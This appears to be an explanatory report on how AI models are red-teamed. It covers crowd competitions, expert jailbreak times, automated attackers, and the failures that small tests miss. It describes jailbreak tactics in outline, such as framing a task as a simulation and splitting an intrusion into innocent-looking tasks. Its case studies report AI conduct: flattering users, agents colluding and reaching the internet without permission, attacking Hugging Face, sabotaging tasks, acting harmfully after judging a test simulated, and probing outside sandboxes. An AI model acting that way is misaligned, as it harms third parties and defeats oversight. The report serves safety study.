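Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest family presented the agent's situation as a simulation. It contained 63 successful attacks, all written by one participant, and worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Three other families also came from one person each, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

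Small teams can easily miss ideas that few people have. A team of ten picked at random from the 464 participants would have had about an 8% chance of including any of the four people who each found a family that no one else did. A developer would pick more carefully, and another team member might have come up with the same idea. Still, these odds are a good reason to recruit widely when the aim is variety.

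A developer also needs to know when a campaign has stopped finding new kinds of failure. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they often use the *Good–Turing estimate*. It approximates the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of findings. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

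Suppose testers have found 20 ways to get burglary instructions from the chatbot in the earlier example. Eight use fiction, five involve pretending to be a locksmith, four use translation, and three are each unlike any of the others. Because those three make up 15% of the findings, the next finding has about a 15% chance of being a new type.

If the 20 findings are put in random order, the last one is a new kind only if no other finding is of the same kind. That is true of three of the 20, so the chance is three in 20. The next finding should have about the same chance of being a new kind if it comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

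The estimate gives the chance that the next success, rather than the next attempt, will reveal a new kind of failure. If 3% of attempts succeed and 15% of successes are of a new kind, testers will find a new kind about once every 220 attempts. If the developer then improves the model until only 0.5% of attempts succeed, and only 2% of successes are of a new kind, testers will need about 10,000 attempts for each new kind. Making a model more robust can therefore increase the number of attempts needed for each new finding, even if many kinds of failure remain.

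Competitions reward red-teamers for repeating a trick that works, which can easily spoil the estimate. If one tester rewords the fiction trick 80 more times, the list grows to 100 findings, but still only three are the sole example of their kind. The estimate drops from 15% to 3%, although nobody has looked for new kinds of attack. One remedy is to count each kind at most once per person.

Applying this to the five families in the Arena gives 13 findings, with one from each of the four families that had a single author and nine from the fifth. Four of the 13 are the only finding in their family, so the next finding of this kind would have about a 31% chance of belonging to a new family. Five families are far too few for a reliable figure, but there is no sign in them that the crowd had exhausted this kind of attack.

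The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attacks into nearly 1,000 groups, then reduced these to 27 broad strategies. Participants used each strategy in more than 1,500 attempts, so the chance of finding a new one would appear to be zero. If each distinct wording counted as a kind, almost every finding would be new. A useful definition lies between these two, perhaps "failures that the same repair would fix", and a developer should choose it before looking at the results.

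The estimate also doesn't measure severity. A 1% chance that the next finding is new might be acceptable for rude language but much too high for help with a weapon.

### The price of a campaign

Crowds are cheap when measured by prize money. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge offered $171,800, or about $2.80 per success, and the Arena offered $40,000, or about $4.60 per success. Both work out at roughly $86 per participant, which would buy perhaps an hour of an expert's time at ordinary professional rates.

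Anthropic's two exercises look much more expensive by this measure. The invited bounty cost about $840 per report, and the public test cost about $13,750 for each of its four winners. But a success in the agent competitions meant breaking one rule in one scenario, while a winner of the public test had to get past a specialised defence eight times, so a low price per success may only mean that the target was easy. Per hour of estimated effort, Anthropic paid about $20 in the bounty and $15 in the public test.

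Prizes are only part of the cost, because organisers also have to build the scenarios, run the models and settle disputes. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, automated judges ruled first. Participants could then appeal to a stronger model, and finally to staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. Replaying the selected attacks across the models cost only about $1,000 in computing. Finding attacks costs much more than replaying them, which is another reason to reuse them.

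Each additional participant makes secrecy harder. Both competitions hid the models' names, but anyone who talks to an anonymous model for long enough can still learn what it can do. Successful attacks are sensitive too, since they would help criminals as much as developers. Gray Swan published only 95 attacks from the Arena. All of them targeted the Qwen model, and none had worked on a closed model. It gave each company the attacks on its own models and shared the full set with the British and American government institutes. This is sensible, but outsiders can't check most of the results.

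**Hazardous content** limits what a crowd can test. A successful attack on a weapons filter could give a stranger dangerous instructions, whereas successful attacks in the agent competitions usually just moved pretend data between pretend tools. Anthropic chose bounty questions whose answers would not be hazardous, and considered applicants' ethical judgement as well as their experience. But the filter may handle these substitute questions differently from the ones a developer is worried about.

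Hazardous material also interferes with automated grading. The grader in the public test was a version of Claude, and it refused to mark about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% for one question. Most people ran it again. Anthropic later calculated that a repaired grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. That error is small, but when a campaign finds only one universal jailbreak, a single wrong mark could change its main result.

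**Duplicates and flukes** take time to sort out. A developer has to remove exact copies, recognise that 63 entries are one idea, and check that an attack works more than once. The Arena's organisers tested each attack only once during the competition. When they reran a selection on the models where those attacks had originally worked, many failed, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. A small team is well suited to testing each attack on a shortlist ten times.

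Sorting so many submissions delays the feedback that attackers need to improve. Anthropic said it kept a later bounty invite-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). A developer that wants attackers to learn quickly may do better with fewer of them, unless it can automate the grading.

**Time to repair** may be the most important drawback of a large campaign before a release. In the public test, Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged so that everyone attacked the same target. In ordinary use, it could have updated them or investigated accounts that kept triggering them. Deeper repairs take longer. The redesigned classifiers were tried on real traffic in December 2025, ten months after the public test, although intermediate versions were in use by then and much of the work went into reducing computing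 costs.

Models also change while a campaign is under way. By the time Dziemian and colleagues replayed their selected attacks, they could include Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition. Only 16% of the attacks worked on the new model, compared with 45% on the old one. The organisers hope to repeat the exercise every quarter, but if a developer releases models a few weeks apart, the results would still often be about its previous model.

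## Does the attackers' skill matter more than their number?

A developer that releases a new model every few weeks may not have time for a month-long competition. A few experts can be much quicker. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that his team had found universal jailbreaks for every model it had tested in two years of work with most of the large developers. The team needed minutes for some models and hours for others.

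### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. With the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. With the second, AISI had to develop a new one, which took more than seven hours of expert effort, about 40 times as long.

In both cases, AISI measured the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak that made the system comply with most requests about biological misuse. It did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

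AISI reports only one search time for each of two systems, which is too little data to establish a precise ratio. If both systems were equally hard to break, and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of searching, the two times would still differ by a factor of 42 or more in about 5% of such comparisons. This is only a rough guide, because real experts don't search at random.

The figure also reflects the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. If the first developer had blocked that one public jailbreak, AISI might have needed hours for that developer's model too. Blocking published attacks is still worthwhile, since many people who want to misuse a model will never invent their own.

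Other comparisons by AISI show differences almost as large without any passage of time.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

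Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the attackers as well as the defence, and he says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A defence could therefore improve a lot while the time to break it stayed the same.

AISI had not published a second edition of the report by late November 2026, but some newer results have appeared elsewhere. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not check the final ones because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error.

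The security vendor Penligent reports a similar result from the system card for the next model, GPT-5.6. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

These times concern cyber misuse, so they don't extend the earlier comparison. If anything, six hours suggests that cyber safeguards had improved, since Davies needed only about ten minutes to break one earlier model's safeguards against harmful requests outside biology. But a small team could still break a leading model's safeguards in about a day.

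Participants in Anthropic's public test spent about 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak, roughly 500 times AISI's seven hours. That ratio is very weak evidence of how much skill matters, because the targets, questions and working conditions differed. Anthropic's later bounties offer a fairer comparison, because experts found universal jailbreaks that the participants had missed, but those experts also had automated tools, so skill was not their only advantage.

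### What happens when the model is more capable than its attacker

Human testers' skill is hard to measure and harder to vary in an experiment. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, avoided the problem by using language models as both attackers and targets. They removed the refusal training from 22 models so they would agree to attack, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs across 29 targets.

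The attackers used four methods that imitate human persuasion, such as role-play and steering the target over several turns. Each method allowed up to 25 attempts at each of 50 forbidden requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the best method.

As a measure of ability, they took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. They converted each score *x* to ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and defined the capability gap as the attacker's converted score minus the target's. For a typical target, the success rate *S* then follows the formula

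ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

When attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. The table shows the formula's results for two attackers. One scores 62%, about the same as the best attacker in the experiment. The other scores 89.8%, the score Panfilov and colleagues assumed for a human red-teamer.

| Target's score | Success rate of an attacker scoring 62% | Success rate of an attacker scoring 89.8% |
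|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 98% |
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 80% | 9% | 64% |
| 90% | 2% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |

The right-hand column is a forecast from tests between models. No human took part, so it doesn't show that people succeed 30% of the time against a model that scores 90%. The useful finding is that success falls quickly once the target becomes more capable than the attacker.

If the testers are weaker than future users, a good test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a developer uses an attacker that scores 62% to test a model that scores 80%, and the attacker succeeds on 9% of the requests. If somebody later releases an open model that also scores 80%, an attacker using it could expect to succeed on 31%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

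More attempts could make up for some of this difference. If each further round of 25 attempts had an independent 9% chance of breaking a given request, the weaker attacker would need about four rounds, or 100 attempts, to match the stronger one's 31%. Against a model that scores 95%, the same attacker would need about 18 rounds to match an attacker scoring 89.8%. In practice it would probably need more, because requests that resist the first round are likely to be harder, and some may require an approach that the weaker attacker will never produce.

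If the testers are weaker than the model, their failure to break its safeguards is poor evidence that the safeguards work. A low success rate could come from excellent safeguards or from attackers who are much less capable than the model. Developers can partly separate these explanations by testing with attackers of different abilities. If success rises steeply with ability, the weakest attacker's failure is not good evidence that the safeguards work.

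The kind of ability also seems to matter. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than with their scores in science and engineering. That would make sense for methods based on persuasion, though it doesn't prove that knowing psychology makes someone a better attacker. A developer that recruits only chemists to attack a chemistry filter may be missing a useful skill.

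AISI's evidence appears to conflict with the idea that more capable models are harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from the Gray Swan competition. GPQA scores explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

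Both results can be true. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each target, so differences in safety training shifted the curves but didn't obscure their shape. AISI compared models from different developers directly, and those differences could easily outweigh the effect of capability. Four early Llama models in the experiment were also much harder to break than their scores suggested, probably because of their unusually heavy safety training.

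Panfilov and colleagues expect human red-teamers to become less effective as models overtake them. AISI's results from 2026 don't yet show this, although its experts worked for hours and had automated tools, while the automated attackers in the experiment had 25 attempts. A person can also apply a trick learned on one request to the next, which those attackers could not do.

### Skilled users in the real world

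In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

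The operators got past Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. They also told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. Neither trick is very advanced, but an attacker using them in a real intrusion has to know which tasks to set and what to do with the results.

Tests of models from the same period showed more modest abilities. AISI found that the best systems released up to October 2025 completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. But models still struggled with its *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attack needs many successive steps. AISI reported results for the first three of nine stages in one range. Models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the three, but seldom completed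 the other two. AISI did not name the models, so these results may not describe the version of Claude that the group used.

It was reasonable to conclude from these results that no model was ready to carry out a long intrusion alone. The campaign doesn't refute that, because Claude had an operator's help. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing each of five steps. Unaided, it completes all five about 8% of the time. If an operator recognises each failure and lets the model try each step up to three times, the chance rises to 72%, assuming the tries are independent. A test of the unaided model would therefore badly underestimate what it could do for a skilled operator.

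Anthropic said it had expected such abilities to develop, but that how fast they had developed at scale stood out. The gap between unaided and assisted models may have narrowed since then. OpenAI reports that in 2026 GPT-5.5, without help, completed one of AISI's ranges, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

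Security specialists doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for publishing no *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. Without them, outsiders could not confirm the campaign's extent or who was behind it. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

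Some details also call for caution. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. It also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its work. The estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't measure how difficult each part was. If the remaining 10% to 20% included the decisions that made the intrusions succeed, the operators' skill mattered far more than the percentage suggests.

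The case is therefore good evidence that skilled people tried to use a public model for serious hacking, fairly good evidence that the model helped them, and much weaker evidence of how much it helped. The clearest lesson for red-teaming is that some testers should work with the model as an experienced criminal would, in addition to testing whether it refuses and what it can do unaided.

### Many cheap attempts or a few good ones

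*Automated red-teaming* uses a program, often another language model, to write attacks, read the target's answers and try again. The people running it have to choose between a weaker attacker that can make many attempts and a stronger one that can make only a few on the same budget.

Jones and colleagues tested whether their method for forecasting rare failures could predict if a fixed budget is better spent on many attempts by a weak model or fewer attempts by a strong one. Across 223 settings, the forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Where the difference between the options was large, it was right 79% of the time.

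The mistakes were thus more common where a wrong choice mattered less. The method is therefore somewhat more useful than you would think from the 63% figure, but it would still choose wrongly in about one in five of the cases that mattered most. A cautious team could first try each attacker with part of its budget, then spend the rest on whichever does better.

### People against programs

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared automated attacks with human ones on a larger scale. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team's new automated attacks, adapted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

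These rates mostly describe the share of test cases that an attacker broke after a long search, so they don't give the chance that a single attempt would succeed. They differed sharply from the results for fixed lists of old attacks.

| Defence | Success with fixed attacks | Success with adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
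| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who beat every defence they faced. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

That last comparison favours the humans because it sets one automated method against everything the crowd found. If each of 500 people independently had only a 1% chance of breaking a particular case, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one would succeed. The result shows that a large group can find attacks this program missed, but not that a typical participant was better than the program. Many were probably worse, since a few people produce most of the successes in such competitions.

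Knowledge of a defence can help an attacker even when the number of attackers stays the same. An automated attacker got past a defence called MELON 76% of the time without any information about it, and 95% of the time with full information about how it worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend telling human red-teamers about the defences they face. Developers may prefer to keep those details secret, but a criminal could learn some of them by experimenting or from a leak.

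The 12 defences were mostly research designs, tested one at a time. A frontier developer usually combines several protections and can suspend the account of anyone who keeps attacking, so the success rates don't apply directly to its products. But a developer that relies on a fixed set of attacks to test its protections has the same problem as those who designed the defences.

### What automation gives a small team

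Automation lets a handful of people make more attempts than a crowd could. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes how AISI's red team responded when a chatbot refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The team used an algorithm it had built to send thousands of questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave a recipe.

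In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So automated attackers can now do some of the work that had most required experts, although it took experts to invent the technique.

Developers use automation on a far larger scale. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would take a single Nvidia A100 chip about 80 years. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, this would cost just over $1 million, nearly three times the combined prize money of Anthropic's first bounty, its public test and the two Gray Swan competitions.

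OpenAI used jailbreaks from this search to improve its filters for GPT-5.6 and planned to keep running the automated attacks after release. For GPT-6 Astra, it repeated attacks from earlier tests and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the share of requests not refused fell nearly fivefold. But OpenAI chose the tests, and they measure the model's refusals without the filters around it.

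GPT-5.6 also shows that human experts are still needed even when a developer runs a huge number of automated attacks. Despite all the computing OpenAI used, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch. Some of OpenAI's search may have come after those rounds, so the two efforts can't be compared directly. Still, a developer that relied only on its own automated search would have missed attacks that a small outside team could find in hours.

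Human testers can also reconsider what counts as a successful attack. They can notice that a supposed success is harmless, or that a refusal contains a useful fact the scoring rules overlooked. An automated attacker needs a score to improve its attacks, and it may learn to fool the model that gives the score. Nasr and colleagues found this problem with automated judges and checked all their successful attacks by hand.

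People have also often invented new types of attack. Panfilov and colleagues cite splitting a forbidden request into parts and rephrasing it in the past tense as tricks that humans found and automated methods had not produced on their own. Once known, such tricks worked on many models. Automated methods, however, find strings of odd text that work well but that no person would think of typing.

A small team can combine these strengths by having experts look for a new idea, then using a program to try thousands of variations on it. The program lets the team explore each idea much more thoroughly, but the choice of ideas still depends on the experts.

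## Which failures need conditions that a small test lacks?

Skilled testers with plenty of attempts can still miss a failure if their test leaves out something the failure depends on, such as a long conversation, a question nobody thought to ask, or the presence of other agents. For three failures, from 2023, 2025 and 2026, what the developer tested can be compared with what happened afterwards.

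### Bing Chat

Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, its specialists attacked the raw GPT-4 model and then, in weekly sprints, the product itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft also gave a few national security experts access to the raw model and interviewed them about the risks in their field.

Microsoft began giving the public access to its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for about two hours, and it told him that it loved him and he should leave his wife. On 15 February, Microsoft acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that didn't fit its intended tone. Two days later, the company limited each session to five questions.

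The Forum's account doesn't give the length of the specialists' conversations, so some may have been long. But a weekly sprint through a list of priority features encourages testers to try something, write down the result and move on. Microsoft also admitted that it had not fully envisioned people chatting with a search engine for entertainment.

Very long conversations were rare even in public use, where Microsoft said that only about 1% had 50 messages or more. Suppose that one in ten of those went badly wrong and shorter ones never did. A tester who read 300 conversations from ordinary use would have about a 26% chance of seeing the failure, whereas one who held ten very long conversations would have a 65% chance. The missing test was therefore quite small and mainly required longer conversations.

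The five-question limit prevented the long conversations that triggered the fault, but it did not fix the fault. It was still a sensible emergency measure, because it kept users to the short exchanges that Microsoft's tests had probably covered best.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

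OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests before the launch. The offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets, generally looked good. So did an *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so an update like this one would not necessarily have been red-teamed.

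The company's own expert testers also tried the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between acting on their unease and relying on the good results, and it launched the update.

The A/B test reached only a tiny part of ChatGPT's audience, which OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put at 500 million people a week, but a bigger test would probably have given the same answer. The test measured approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update's training had also used the thumbs ratings as a new reward, so the model had learned to do well at more or less what the test measured. If 55% of users prefer a flattering model, tests with 1,000 and a million comparisons will both favour that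 model, with the first putting the figure between about 52% and 58% and the second between 54.9% and 55.1%.

A longer trial might have helped more. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as saying it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy flattering answers for a week and later regret the advice in them. OpenAI also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Testers who start each conversation without that memory would miss those cases.

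Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts' impressions. That seems right about this launch, but it's easier to say afterwards, because experts may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the others. An update that made them uneasy would then have about a 12% chance of a serious fault, up from 5%. That would justify a few more days of testing, though hardly cancelling the launch.

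A targeted test for sycophancy in GPT-4o could have been small. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had no sycophancy test in its launch process. Testers could have described 30 obviously bad plans to the old and new versions and counted how many each version approved. If the old version approved three and the new one approved 15, chance would be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI mainly lacked attention to a weak signal and a way to measure it.

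The company has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good.

### Agents that found one another

The third failure did involve large numbers of agents. ExploitGym is a test of hacking ability in which an agent must turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents at once, each of which was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face, which took place between 11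 and 13 July.

Around 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

Earlier runs had shown clear signs of this behaviour. OpenAI traced the first ones back to training in May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
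|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes asking one another for files during training, and in some cases reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both at around the end of this period |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the service that carried their messages, during an ExploitGym evaluation | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
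| 4–7 July | Sent so much traffic that the service went down | OpenAI took it offline, put new restrictions in place and resumed its cyber evaluations |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly agrees. It says that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders who handle incidents had not grasped the message board's significance. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

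The evidence for the signs in May comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at the company, and almost all the material they studied dated from 7 July or later. But the one earlier record they saw, from 26 June, shows an agent finding a message board.

Each of these signs was small, but the runs that produced them may not have been, since training can involve millions of attempts. In May, one agent left a note asking for a missing file, and others later came across similar notes. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, so counting messages alone would have shown no trend.

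Even a tester who took the notes seriously could not easily have predicted what hundreds of agents would do together. A typical small test would have lacked most of the conditions that combined in July.

**Impossible tasks** gave the agents a reason to look for help. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A team preparing a quick test would naturally choose tasks that work properly, which would remove the main trigger.

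**Long working time** gave agents the opportunity to join the board. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and those that reasoned more were more likely to join.

A note led to a conversation because **other agents were working at the same time**. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some later sabotaged their own chances of completing a task so that the group could learn from the result, which an agent working alone would have no reason to do.

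The number of agents running together matters here, not just the total number of attempts. Suppose one agent in 1,000 leaves a message where others in the same run can find it, and half of the others respond if there is one. One run of 20,000 agents will almost certainly contain a message, and about 10,000 agents will respond. A thousand separate runs of 20 agents use just as many agents, but only about 20 of those runs will contain a message, and fewer than 200 agents will respond. By the rule of three, the two tests would be equally informative.

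Testers could still create the missing condition artificially in a small test by leaving a note from an invented agent where a real one will find it, then checking whether the real one replies. If 20% of agents would reply, 14 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one reply. Such a test would show whether agents are willing to collude, but not what a large group could achieve by colluding. Agents in AISI's July runs also reused material that others had left online, so the behaviour isn't confined to OpenAI's research model.

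The incident is poor evidence of how the same models would behave for customers. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. A test without those protections can therefore exaggerate the danger to the public while correctly showing the danger to anyone whose systems the models can reach from the laboratory.

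### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Much of today's testing still has the problem seen with Bing Chat, because a fixed list of single prompts is easy to run and repeat. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. If those tests contain only opening messages, the claim doesn't cover how the model behaves later in a conversation.

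People often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Anthropic warns that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds harmless on its own, but together they show that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target.

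Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This rule is sensible because one set of dangerous instructions does harm however good the other answers were.

The rule also makes longer conversations fail more often, even when earlier exchanges have no effect on later answers. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being inappropriate, about 10% of five-answer conversations will fail, and so will about 33% of those with 20 answers. To find out whether earlier exchanges make the model more likely to fail, testers have to compare the failure rate of later answers with the rate for the same requests sent as opening messages. If the tenth answer is inappropriate 15% of the time, and the same request fails only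 2% of the time as an opening message, the earlier exchanges probably raised the failure rate.

Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI systems, tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and found that attacks over several turns worked on every one, with success rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. Those rates presumably count a whole conversation as one attempt. Single-message attacks had success rates from 2.19% to 64.91%. Some of that gap must come from the extra chances that a conversation gives an attacker. More worryingly, Cisco also reports that the models ranked differently on the two kinds of test. A developer that used single messages to choose between two checkpoints could therefore release the one that is more vulnerable to attacks over several turns.

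Conversation tests take more work. Three hundred conversations of 20 turns require 6,000 answers, and a person or an automated grader has to judge them all. A simulated user may also stop sooner than a real one, or never ask unexpected questions, such as asking a search engine about its feelings. For a small team, it may work best to combine many short simulated conversations with a few people who can spend an afternoon on a single conversation.

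### Models that recognise a test

Even a long and realistic conversation may give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". This awareness doesn't always appear in a model's output, so testers can count only the cases in which it does.

In a recent study of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic simulated a situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved and put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, into it. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. Each time a model took a harmful action, it had first stated that its environment was simulated.

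How much this reveals depends on how often the models said the same thing in runs where they behaved well. Suppose the models called the environment simulated in 95% of all runs, and ten runs were harmful. They would then say it in all ten harmful runs about 60% of the time by chance. If they said it in only 20% of all runs, saying it in all ten harmful ones would be practically impossible unless the remark and the harm were connected.

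Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. The models may behave better outside the test, as in OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, because a model that thinks nothing is real has less reason to hold back. But they may also one day mistake a real system for a simulated one.

The ExploitGym agents also knew they were taking a test, and this seems to have made them behave worse. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would check their records for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

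Running more tests doesn't fix this problem, because it only measures the model's test behaviour more precisely. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 0.1% of the tasks it identifies as tests and in 5% of all others. If it identifies 90% of tests, the measured failure rate will settle at about 0.6%, roughly an eighth of the 5% rate in real use. Going from 300 runs to 300,000 would only bring the estimate closer to 0.6%.

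Extra runs can help if testers know which tests the model failed to recognise. In this example, 3,000 runs would include about 300 unrecognised ones, with around 15 failures among them, which gives the correct rate of about 5%. But this requires the model's output to show when it has recognised a test. The unrecognised tests may also differ from the rest, for example by being simpler, so their failure rate might not apply to harder work.

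Small changes to a test can matter as much as recognition. Anthropic's Siren evaluation, published on 24 November 2026, gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent Claude models looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. When their instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. A developer testing the same models on the same scenarios could therefore get rates at least ten times apart, depending on whether the instructions included that description.

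Siren also measured how often models misused what they found. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series. It adds that these rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use.

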